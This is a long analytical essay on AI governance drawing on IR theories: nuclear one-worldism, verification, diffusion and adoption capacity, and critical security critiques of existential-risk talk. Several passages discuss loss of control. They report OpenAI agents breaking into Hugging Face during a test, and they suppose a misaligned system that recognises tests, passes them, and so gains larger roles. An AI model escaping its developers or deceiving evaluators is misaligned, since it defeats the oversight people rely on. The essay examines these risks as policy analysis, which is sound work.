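Nuclear one-worldism is the view that nuclear weapons make a fundamental change of world political order necessary for survival. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A large nuclear war could end civilisation and might kill everyone.
2. If several states keep nuclear weapons under anarchy, such a war is likely in the long run.
3. Deterrence, arms control and other limited remedies leave anarchy in place.
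4. World political order must therefore change.

The evidence for the first premise improved after one-worldism had gone out of fashion. Deudney's 2024 chapter, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, dates the idea's heyday to between 1945 and about 1960. At that time the superpowers had not yet built most of their nuclear weapons, and nobody knew that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. By the time scientists worked that out in the 1980s, most strategists had long settled on deterrence.

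Campbell Craig, a professor of international relations at Cardiff University, defended the second premise in an interview with E-International Relations. He borrowed the novelist Martin Amis's remark that deterrence would have to last "roughly between now and the death of the sun". At the 1 per cent yearly risk in Rendall's example, the chance of a nuclear war within a century is about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 10 per cent over a century, but it rises to about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

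Like Rendall's conclusion, this depends on the yearly risk staying the same. One-worldists doubt that states can keep reducing it under anarchy, because any government can undo what an earlier one agreed to. Recent history gives them some support. Deudney describes how the arms control that helped end the Cold War has broken down since about 2000, with the United States leaving several major treaties. But a world government would carry a yearly risk too, since it might break up in a civil war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The premise supports world government only if that risk is lower than the risk under anarchy.

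On the third premise, Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* sorts the limited remedies into four groups. States can keep deterrence stable through arms control, people can come to find nuclear weapons as abhorrent as slavery, one state can become strong enough to overcome everyone else's arsenal, or nuclear weapons can spread until every government is too frightened to fight. Craig thinks none of these remedies is permanent. On the second, for example, he argues that people who are free to reject nuclear weapons are also free to change their minds later.

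### A world state or a union without a ruler

One-worldists disagree about what should replace anarchy. Craig wants a world state as the constructivist Alexander Wendt defines it. Such a state would have a monopoly of force that its subjects accept as legitimate, have the final say in law, and be able to act as a single body. Craig concentrates on the monopoly because if even one member kept its nuclear weapons, that member could break the law, and the world government would have to give way or fight a nuclear war.

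His main evidence is the failure of the American plans of 1946. A State Department report, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international agency that would inspect every country and gradually take over American atomic materials and plants. Then news of Soviet atomic spying broke, and Truman and his advisers decided the risk of cheating was too great. Under the harsher version that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations, the United States would hand over nothing until inspection was complete, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union already had an atomic project, so accepting the Baruch Plan would have exposed the Soviets to immediate punishment.

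Craig concludes that neither side would disarm unless it was certain that the other had too. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that even a "99% guarantee" would not be enough. He infers that only a world state could offer that certainty. But this history is at least as good evidence that great powers won't create one. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the time, had decided by 1960 that survival required a world state, but that the superpowers would not agree to one until they had settled their struggle for power. Craig hopes that fear of a shared danger will make great powers compromise, though it did not in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

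Deudney wants a union in which states restrain one another, with no single ruler. Neither the states nor the union would have nuclear weapons ready for use. The union would start by making a full inventory of the uranium and plutonium usable in bombs and ending production of more. States would keep the means to rebuild a few weapons at isolated, heavily defended sites that other states could watch. Leaders who broke the rules would personally face criminal charges, and members could withdraw. Deudney compares states before the nuclear age to billiard balls, which can collide without much harm, states since then to eggs, and the union he wants to an egg carton.

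He rejects a world state because governments have often killed their own people, and nobody could escape or overthrow a global one. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because states built powerful armies to deal with other states, and a government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

One of Craig's two objections is that the United States would in practice run such a union, so Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did. This objection is strong against Deudney's 2012 article with John Ikenberry, in which they hoped for the worldwide triumph of liberalism, but weaker against the 2024 chapter, in which states without nuclear weapons could start on parts of the union by themselves.

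The other objection is that bombs are small and easy to hide, so the union would need strong police powers and would turn into a state after all. Deudney's defended sites partly answer this. A country that hid ten bombs could blackmail the world if everyone else had destroyed the means of making them, but it would gain much less if the others could rebuild theirs within weeks. Craig could fairly reply that countries a few weeks away from nuclear weapons, and free to leave the union, still live under anarchy.

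### Who has applied this to AI

Deudney himself took up the problem of controlling superintelligence in "Bounding Superpowers", which he published with Devanshu Singh in 2024. The title recalls *Bounding Power*, his 2007 book on restraining power without a single ruler.

The connection is looser in the work of Lewis-Jones, a doctoral student in politics and international relations at Cardiff. Lewis-Jones's 2025 article on existential security compares Craig's proposal with Deudney's, but it is about nuclear weapons and does not discuss AI. Lewis-Jones argues that states that know about the danger keep relying on deterrence because they want "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are. NATO, for instance, has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Lewis-Jones recommends "common security", in which great powers recognise one another's equal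 right to survive, rather than a world state.

A similar attachment might make the United States reluctant to limit AI, since Americans are used to leading in technology. But the money at stake would also make it reluctant, and the two motives would be hard to tell apart.

Waqar Zaidi, a historian, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked on international relations before moving into AI governance, studied the Baruch Plan in 2021 for lessons about controlling powerful technologies. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. All three worked on AI policy rather than in academic international relations.

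In presenting *Global Governance and International Cooperation*, the Global Governance Forum also asked states to hold a general conference before 2030 to review the United Nations Charter and begin dealing with global catastrophic risks. Article 109 of the Charter allows such a conference, but any amendment would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so they would keep the veto that Baruch wanted to take away.

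### How well the comparison holds

A world state could remove most of the danger of nuclear war by collecting every warhead and locking them up. A misaligned AI, however, would be dangerous whoever owned it, including a world government. Ending anarchy would help by removing the pressure to race, but researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem. In the earlier worked example, the two racing states still faced a 5 per cent chance of losing control after both became cautious, compared with 30 per cent before.

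In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models and many people use them for ordinary work. A country can surrender its warheads and keep its nuclear power stations, but if it gave up its most advanced AI, it would also lose a tool that its hospitals and factories use. An agreement would probably have to limit AI capability and let people keep everything below the limit.

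Hatz noted that nuclear material is easier to detect than chips. It is also scarce. Deudney estimates that all the uranium and plutonium suitable for weapons would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium. Counting chips instead of AI models has a precedent, because American and Soviet negotiators mostly limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads. But a warhead always needs something to carry it, while a stolen model can run on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it.

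The comparison is weakest if the central authority builds the dangerous system itself. A store of old warheads does not become more capable over time, whereas a world laboratory such as the proposed consortium would be trying to make its AI more capable. It could take its time, since it would have no rivals, and it could stop when a test went badly. But if it lost control, nobody outside would have a similarly powerful AI to respond with. Even a world government that banned superintelligence might want very capable AI to search for secret projects, and so have a reason to build what it had forbidden to others.

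A union like Deudney's could forbid everyone to build superintelligence, so there would be no world laboratory. But his safeguard against cheating does not carry over to AI. A country that rebuilds an old bomb design knows roughly what it will get, which is less true of a country training a new AI system. If countries kept idle data centres to respond to cheating, one violation could set off the kind of hurried race to train new systems that the union was meant to prevent.

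### Tyranny without an exit

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, argues against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He supports free trade and nearly open borders, and thinks a world state would destroy much of what is good about both. People who dislike their government can now sometimes leave, which he calls voting with their feet, but under a world government they would have nowhere to go. Governments also compete for workers and investment and copy one another's successes, which a single world government could not do.

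His greatest fear is dictatorship. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A global dictatorship would have no rivals to defeat it or to show its subjects another way to live, and no one could deter it from using its nuclear weapons on a rebellious city.

Somin supports this with a calculation similar to the one-worldists'. He assumes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and says that this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. The correct figure is 63 per cent, which strengthens his argument; 37 per cent is the chance that the government stays democratic.

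Both sides are therefore worried about small yearly risks of something permanent, so it makes sense to add the risks together. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe under anarchy is 1 per cent, or about 63 per cent over a century, and a world government would cut it to 0.2 per cent a year. If the government also had a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship, the total risk would be about 0.5 per cent a year, or 39 per cent over a century, which is better than under anarchy. If the chance of dictatorship were 1 per cent a year, the total over a century would be about 70 per cent, which is worse, though someone who thinks extinction is much worse than dictatorship might still prefer the world government.

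Craig calls the fear of tyranny "perfectly justifiable" but thinks scholars should look for ways to prevent it, because he believes only a world state would work. He doesn't say what those ways are. AI makes them harder to find, since a government with loyal machines would depend less on people who might disobey. Somin mentions that better surveillance could also protect a global dictatorship from revolt.

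Somin would rather have a few major powers cooperate. He points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. He argues that when only a few participants matter, each knows that the whole agreement will collapse if it cheats, so it has a good reason not to. Only a few states could build superintelligence soon, too. But a country that secretly released some banned gases did limited damage, and other countries had time to find out. If a secret AI project could give its owner a decisive advantage, or escape its owner's control, a single violation might be enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

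### The problem of checking

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to show that how much doubt a government accepts is a political decision that no instrument can make.

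Daley considers an agreement far more modest than world government. Under it, the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain amount of computing power, and a joint body would compare records from the chips with lists of who owned them. Neither country would have to limit its AI, but each would get a warning of what the other was doing.

Daley argues that even this would be difficult, because solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better software for analysing the records would catch more cheating but would also let inspectors work out more secrets from the same data. The country under inspection would then want to release less. That would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more inspections.

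Craig and Deudney would draw different lessons from the difficulty of checking compliance. Craig saw it as the reason the plans of 1946 failed and only a world state could succeed. It is a more direct problem for Deudney, whose union depends on members watching one another. Yet a world state would also have to find hidden data centres, and governments do not find every illegal laboratory in their own countries.

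Several writers are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear inspection and warns against designing everything around the worst case. He wants experts to start the technical work now, even though an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification specialists. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* expects AI arms control to fail without verification and suggests that Australia could help provide it.

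Whether imperfect checking is good enough depends partly on how long cheating takes. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any one year, a project that takes three years has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden, while one that takes six months has about a 45 per cent chance. Panda's advice therefore suits a world in which superintelligence requires years of work in enormous buildings. It would be much less reassuring if a small group could build it quickly with a stolen model.

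Daley also argues that two countries will want to exchange warnings only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting one. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, the country in front would have little reason to reveal how far ahead it was. Those who most fear a race therefore have particular reason to doubt that such an agreement will be reached.

### A cartel instead of a government

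In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something much less ambitious, a cartel of states and companies. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A country that lets inspectors into a nuclear power station reveals little about its armed forces, but inspectors of advanced AI would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

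Members of the cartel might keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI by putting hidden identifying marks in military systems, running them on separate chips and networks, or requiring them to explain their decisions in a form people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members.

Governments have created such differences before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart, which made it easier to limit the missiles.

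Vaynman and Volpe also explain why companies might join. Timber firms accept the Forest Stewardship Council's rules because certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in lost trade. Governments can also do expensive work for an industry, as when customs officers check diamonds under the Kimberley Process. AI companies would similarly want to sell to governments and have a say in the rules.

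This approach is more practical than a world state and takes account of who owns AI. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), also prefer several overlapping institutions to one global body, but warn that differences in how countries regulate AI could fragment such a system.

The cartel is meant to stop states from hiding military AI behind civilian AI, so that they can still limit weapons later. That is a different danger from losing control of AI, since a correctly labeled civilian model could still be misaligned. Members could add safety rules, such as outside tests before release or limits on what a system may do without permission, and the same commercial rewards might persuade companies to accept them.

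Those rewards would probably work best while the stakes are moderate. Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel is possible only if the first state to get AGI cannot use it to eliminate its adversaries and nobody can gain much by cheating. One-worldists who write about AI tend to fear that neither condition will hold. A company that believed it was six months from superintelligence could gain far more by breaking the rules than it would lose in government contracts.

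## Diffusion and adoption capacity as rival accounts of what matters

Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would fail if the first state to build AGI could eliminate its rivals. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz give reasons to doubt that being first matters so much. In their theories, a technology changes the balance of power when a country or an army, often not the inventor, learns to use it well. They therefore study diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or among armed forces.

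### Why the inventor may not win

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding proposed a theory to replace the standard "leading sectors" explanation, in which a country pioneers a fast-growing new industry, keeps most of the innovations and profits for itself, and overtakes its rivals. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. They keep improving, are useful in nearly every industry, and need other inventions to work well. His main examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer.

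A technology like this does little for an economy at first. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little because they kept the shafts and belts that had carried power from one central engine. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Thousands of firms have to work out such changes for themselves, so a country needs many people who can adapt the technology to a particular business. In Ding's theory, universities and technical associations supply those people by turning the pioneers' discoveries into standard methods that an ordinary engineer can learn. Productivity then rises across the economy, which increases the country's power.

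Suppose a country invents something that makes firms 30 per cent more productive, but only a tenth of its economy adopts it. The country's output rises by 3 per cent. If a rival has an inferior version that makes firms 20 per cent more productive, and 60 per cent of its economy adopts it, the rival's output rises by 12 per cent.

Ding's best historical case is the United States, which overtook Britain between 1870 and 1913. The Americans did not lead in science. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview with the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Ding points out that the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. But the United States trained more mechanical engineers, who could put new machinery to work in many industries. Japan, by contrast, led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s and raised its productivity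 from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 per cent of it. But it never overtook the United States, which was better at getting computers into other industries, including services.

These cases show fairly convincingly that scientific leadership isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that engineering skill decided the outcome, because there have been only three industrial revolutions and the countries differed in many other ways. The United States, for example, had far more land and people than Britain.

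Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021). They expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to be broad and delayed, and to favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Their own discipline had mostly ignored the subject. Of 365 articles in JSTOR that mentioned general-purpose technology, 262 were in economics and only 33 in political science or international relations.

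### What an army must pay and change

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is about particular military innovations. Adoption capacity is the money, skills and organisational flexibility a state needs to put a new technology to use. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that financial cost and the amount of organisational change required determine how an innovation spreads. The financial cost depends on the unit price and on whether civilian companies already make something similar. An innovation is hard to adopt if it changes what a force sees as its main job, or threatens the standing of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

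If an innovation is expensive but fits easily into existing forces, rich states adopt it and extend their lead. If it also requires great organisational change, even a rich and experienced military may fail to adopt it, which gives newer powers an opening.

The aircraft carrier was difficult on both counts. The British admirals who first used carriers only to support battleships had made their careers on battleships. Other countries struggled even after everyone knew how best to use a carrier, because it is hard to run the ship, launch and recover its aircraft and coordinate with the rest of the fleet all at once. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, the Chinese navy had been working on carriers for 20 years and was only starting to become competent.

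Organisational flexibility is difficult to measure. Horowitz also applied his theory to suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a terrorist group to change how it operates, and he used a group's age to measure its rigidity. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics argued that size was a better measure. Until scholars settle how to measure flexibility, they can more easily use the theory to explain why an army failed to adapt than to predict whether one will.

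With AI, one variable may be low and the other high. Copying a trained model costs very little, but letting it make decisions that officers used to make could change an army more than the aircraft carrier changed navies. Danzig, the former Navy Secretary who wrote about military accidents in 2018, now also emphasises what he calls assimilation. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, quotes his comparison of an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

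### AI as a normal technology

The closest allies of these scholars outside the discipline are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish progress in AI models from building products, which is slower, and from organisations changing to use those products, which is slower still. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

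In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also distinguish intelligence from power. However intelligent a system is, its power depends on its tools, money and authority, and people can decide how much of these to give it.

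### How fast AI was spreading by 2026

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of whether it spreads slowly, because it gives a person who asks a chatbot for recipes the same weight as a general who asks it for targets. The work people have handed over to AI is a more useful measure. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American forces were using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran by early 2026, little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The analyst whose report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship was also relying on AI. That analyst could use AI on an existing computer, whereas people could not use electricity until power stations and cables had been built.

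But Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks the Pentagon is adopting AI too slowly. In a podcast interview for Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said it was time to "hit the accelerator" on uses that had proved effective. Three months earlier, he and Lauren Kahn had written for the Council on Foreign Relations that military adoption was outpacing global cooperation. The two complaints are compatible, because a military can adopt AI too slowly for its own purposes and still move faster than diplomats can agree on rules.

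This evidence fits Ding's theory if individual tasks change quickly and organisations change slowly. The large productivity gains may then be many years away, but dangerous mistakes may come much sooner, since the ship incident required only one analyst and a credulous chain of command.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to install and secure them. It argues that an AGI could do that work itself and even train the staff, leaving regulation as the main thing slowing adoption. If so, a country could buy the engineering skill that Ding considers scarce. Adopters would also understand less about their new systems, because the AI would have installed them.

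Ding has answered a related objection, that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that history is no guide. He accepts that AI may help laboratories build better AI, but he expects its commercial use to stay messy. He thinks people will have to monitor the systems and reorganise their work around them, and that this will take decades.

Self-improvement may also have limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the idea that AI could improve so fast that its abilities would, in theory, become infinite by a fixed date. This could happen only if the time each generation takes to produce the next fell rapidly towards zero. If the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. If each took at least a month, no more than 12 would. Even 12 generations in a year could leave most of the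 economy far behind what the laboratories had built.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Readers could take three claims from this work:

1. Building AGI first will not give a state a sudden, decisive lead.
2. AI's effects on economies and armies will come slowly.
3. Misalignment is therefore a lesser worry.

Ding and Horowitz give good reasons to believe the claims about the lead and the speed, and Fearon has his own doubts about a decisive lead, based on nuclear deterrence. Neither Ding nor Horowitz derives the claim about misalignment from those claims. Horowitz says his 2026 article on AI and nuclear stability hardly deals with AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making that connection, since they treat catastrophic misalignment as speculative and think it should not drive policy.

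Some routes to disaster are less likely if being first in AI brings a state little advantage and adoption is slow. A state that expects little from being first has less reason to neglect safety, and slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures. But misalignment could cause a catastrophe even then.

One reason is that a system can escape from where its developers build it before anyone has adopted it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. They needed only computers connected to the internet, which had already spread around the world, and didn't depend on institutional changes such as a hospital redesigning its wards or an army rewriting its doctrine. Diffusion theory is about how long people take to benefit from a technology, and a system can escape before they do.

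If no lead lasts, more developers will also be able to build advanced AI and could lose control of it. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of losing control in a given year. With ten developers, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 18 per cent, if their risks are independent. Rapid imitation could therefore make it less likely that one country will dominate the others but more likely that someone will lose control.

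Slow adoption can also make people more dependent on AI. Electrified factories became productive when their owners replaced the central shaft with a motor for each machine, after which they could not easily go back to steam. An army or a bank that reorganises around AI will face the same difficulty. It will gain most from AI after it has moved or dismissed the people who used to do the work, which is also when the system will be hardest to switch off. The American government met some of this difficulty in early 2026, when it declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain while its forces were still using Claude in a war.

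Automation bias adds to this dependence, because people who trust an algorithm too much may in effect hand control to it. Horowitz points out that nobody puts much trust in an algorithm that does no better than chance, so the danger grows as the systems improve. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. A society partway through the long process of diffusion that Ding describes might therefore have many people who know just enough about AI to trust it too much.

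### The best reply

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that slow adoption is a safeguard. Horowitz says that armed forces test their systems before using them, and that systems that don't work "won't get fielded". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a machine that followed its instructions to absurd lengths would fail early, while it could do little harm. They regard deceptive systems as an engineering problem that developers can deal with before and after release.

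On this view, a system that escaped early would also have few powerful things to take over because, as Steckler argued, people still operate most military equipment. If armies automate slowly, that will remain true for longer, and defenders will have more time to secure their computers.

This argument is a good answer to the fear that a newly built AI will take over the world within days. As an answer to misalignment in general, it relies heavily on testing, and a misaligned system may be able to recognise tests and pass them. Such a system could then be given a major job because it had performed well in minor ones for years. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that engineers will learn to detect this, but slow adoption does not guarantee that they will.

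Militaries also use systems that don't work properly. Ding himself wrote *Machine Failing*, the 2024 study of accidents with military software. Its cases include the Patriot crews in Iraq, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a merchant ship in 2017. Horowitz acknowledges another weakness. Many small AI systems, each fairly reliable, might interact in dangerous ways that nobody can foresee or measure, though he doubts that such a vague risk is very useful in an argument.

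### Safety has to spread too

Ding's research on safety suggests a more constructive way to connect diffusion with loss of control. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share AI safety research, as the United States shared the locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Ding's 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer" compares that case with later ones and finds that sharing depends on how complicated the technology is. The United States could share basic safety measures in the early 1960s without much contact. For more complex ones, scientists from both countries had to work together until they trusted each other enough to pass on practical know-how without revealing secrets. American and Russian scientists did this between 1994 and 2007, but the United States withheld similar help from China in the 1990s and later from Pakistan. Methods for aligning advanced AI would probably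 be complex, so publishing them might not be enough.

Companies can also spread safety. Ding and Dennis Li (2026) studied why China has good safety records in civil aviation and nuclear power, where many analysts expected accidents. They found that when one firm's accident damages the reputation of its whole industry, international associations have a reason to help the weakest firms improve. AI companies may be in a similar position, since the break-in at Hugging Face made people ask questions about all of them. But associations can spread only existing knowledge. Airlines knew a great deal about preventing crashes, whereas nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligent system has the right goals.

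### Five races and eight futures

Policy writers have tried to combine diffusion with the fear of losing control. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre summarise their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Real AI Race". Kahl is a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Mitre is one of the RAND researchers who listed the five national security problems of AGI. They argue that the United States and China are in five races at once: one to innovate, three to put AI to use (in national security, in the economy, and by supplying it to the rest of the world), and a "race to the bottom" on safety. They think the United States is narrowly ahead in innovation but in a weaker position in the three races to put AI to use.

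Kahl and Mitre place loss of control in the race to the bottom, which they want both countries to avoid. They recommend that the government rehearse for an incident with rogue AI and exchange information on accidents with China. But effort in the other races can make the race to the bottom worse. A government that pushes its agencies to adopt the newest models quickly also gives those models more access, often before anyone has much experience with them. Kahl and Mitre want people and machines to work in teams, which would help only if the people kept enough time and knowledge to disagree with the machine's output.

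Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Feldman, who has built AI systems for the American government, describe eight possible worlds rather than choosing between the theories. Their 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), derives these worlds from three questions: whether AI will become superintelligent or stay "bounded and jagged" (brilliant at some tasks and poor at others), whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

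| AI progress | Copying a breakthrough | China racing? | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Mobilise, and work with China to avoid losing control |
| Superintelligence | Hard | No | Use the lead carefully and let safety catch up |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Prepare society for powerful AI in many hands |
| Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards |
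| Bounded | Hard | Yes | Sustain a long contest in research and adoption |
| Bounded | Hard | No | Spread the benefits and develop safe systems |
| Bounded | Easy | Yes | Get American systems into use abroad first |
| Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the usual choice |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to decide which world is most likely, and then check that their policy would not be disastrous in the others. Distinguishing these worlds helps explain why people disagree. Horowitz and Ding mostly have the bounded worlds in mind, while Aschenbrenner plans for the one in which superintelligence is hard to copy and China is racing.

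The scheme deals less well with loss of control, which is prominent in the superintelligence worlds but less so than deliberate misuse in the bounded ones. The OpenAI agents were jagged in this sense, good enough at hacking to get into another company's systems but far from superintelligent. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that once superintelligence is clearly within reach, policymakers might add the question of whether it will be beneficial or dangerous, but by then there might be little time to influence the answer.

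Segal, who directs the technology programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, also thinks AI's effect on world politics will depend on how far and how fast it develops. He is especially interested in middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They hope that using AI well will matter at least as much as inventing it, as Ding's theory implies it will. Segal warns that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, these countries may never catch up.

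The middle powers' strategy would also leave them exposed if a foreign developer lost control of its models. A country that puts American or Chinese models into its hospitals, banks and ministries depends on systems it did not train and may not be able to inspect. If their developers lost control, the country would have to choose between continuing to use the models and switching off much of its own economy.

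## Existential risk as ideology: the critical security studies reading

A country that relies on foreign AI models also relies largely on their developers to tell it how dangerous those models are. Critical security scholars study this kind of authority. Their loose school includes Carol Cohn, who wrote about the language of nuclear strategists. They ask who called something a threat, whom the response will protect and who gains, while other security scholars usually ask how to meet the threat. The Canadian theorist Robert Cox wrote in 1981 that theory is "always for someone and for some purpose".

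Some of these scholars regard talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, as ideology. Ideology here means a set of ideas that makes an arrangement benefiting some people look natural or necessary for everyone. People can sincerely believe an ideology, and its factual claims can be true. For example, a feudal lord might justify his rents by saying he protected the peasants from bandits, and this justification could be ideology even if the bandits were real.

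Critics make four main charges:

- Talk of "humanity" hides unequal power.
- Apocalyptic language distorts regulation.
- Speculation about the future crowds out present harms.
- AI companies gain authority by defining the danger.

Security scholars have developed the criticisms about humanity and regulation. The best-known criticisms about crowding out and companies come mostly from other fields, though some security scholars share them.

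### Who counts as humanity

Hobson and Corry were responding to Nathan Sears's proposal that security policy should aim at the survival of humanity. Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism came partly from inside the field. They point out that people have long disagreed about who is fully human. Some treated others as part of nature, called them "savages", and used violence against them in the name of civilisation. Speaking of a single humanity also hides the difference between those who create a danger and those who suffer from it. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

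Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the same distinction to sort American texts. Emergency powers against an invading army can end when the army leaves, but powers against risks have no such end point because there will always be conditions that might lead to catastrophe. Their example is Nick Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads to worldwide surveillance and preemptive policing. With AI, a government might start by inspecting a few huge data centres and end up inspecting everyone's computer as powerful models became cheaper to run.

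In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar complaint about values. They argue that the most influential writers on existential risk share a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. Transhumanism is the hope of improving on human beings through technology. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now. Cremer and Kemp think few people accept all three. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

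These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be a catastrophe under Bostrom's original definition. Someone who accepts that definition has a reason to oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they would not have if they only wanted people to survive and govern themselves.

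Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may still be correct. The fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on these values, since a nationalist and a monk could both object to a machine that nobody can stop. Inequality gives many people more reason to worry, because a farmer in Kenya could die in an AI catastrophe without ever having had a vote in the country that built the system. Hobson and Corry's criticism is strongest on who should decide what to do. A treaty written by the United States and China might protect everyone from misaligned AI and still leave those two governments in charge of everyone else.

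### What apocalyptic language does to regulation

*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, an article on nuclear weapons and military AI, examines how visions of catastrophe affect international rules. An "imaginary" is a shared picture of the future that shapes what people think they can or should do. The article identifies two in both debates, exceptionalism and control. People describe each technology as a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, or as one that states need to survive. The article finds that attempts to regulate these weapons increasingly favour managing risks and preventing the weapons from spreading over disarmament or preemptive bans.

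The two descriptions are easy to combine. A powerful state that considers a weapon both uniquely dangerous and indispensable can decide to keep it, handle it carefully and stop others from getting it. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty let the great powers do roughly that.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a related argument in Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues' *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), a collection of short essays on AI and war. She argues that apocalyptic stories raise the status of people who claim to know how the future will go. Quoting Uekötter, she adds that such stories can "shock-frost debates" that people ought to hold openly. Schwarz calls this way of thinking "techno-eschatology", a term that Ben Zweibelson also uses.

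Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues instead that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped win public support for arms control, and that pressure from governments, scientists and health organisations led to the Biological Weapons Convention. That convention was a ban, the kind of measure that critics say apocalyptic language discourages. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter also used the language of catastrophe to call for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems, which went well beyond managing their risks.

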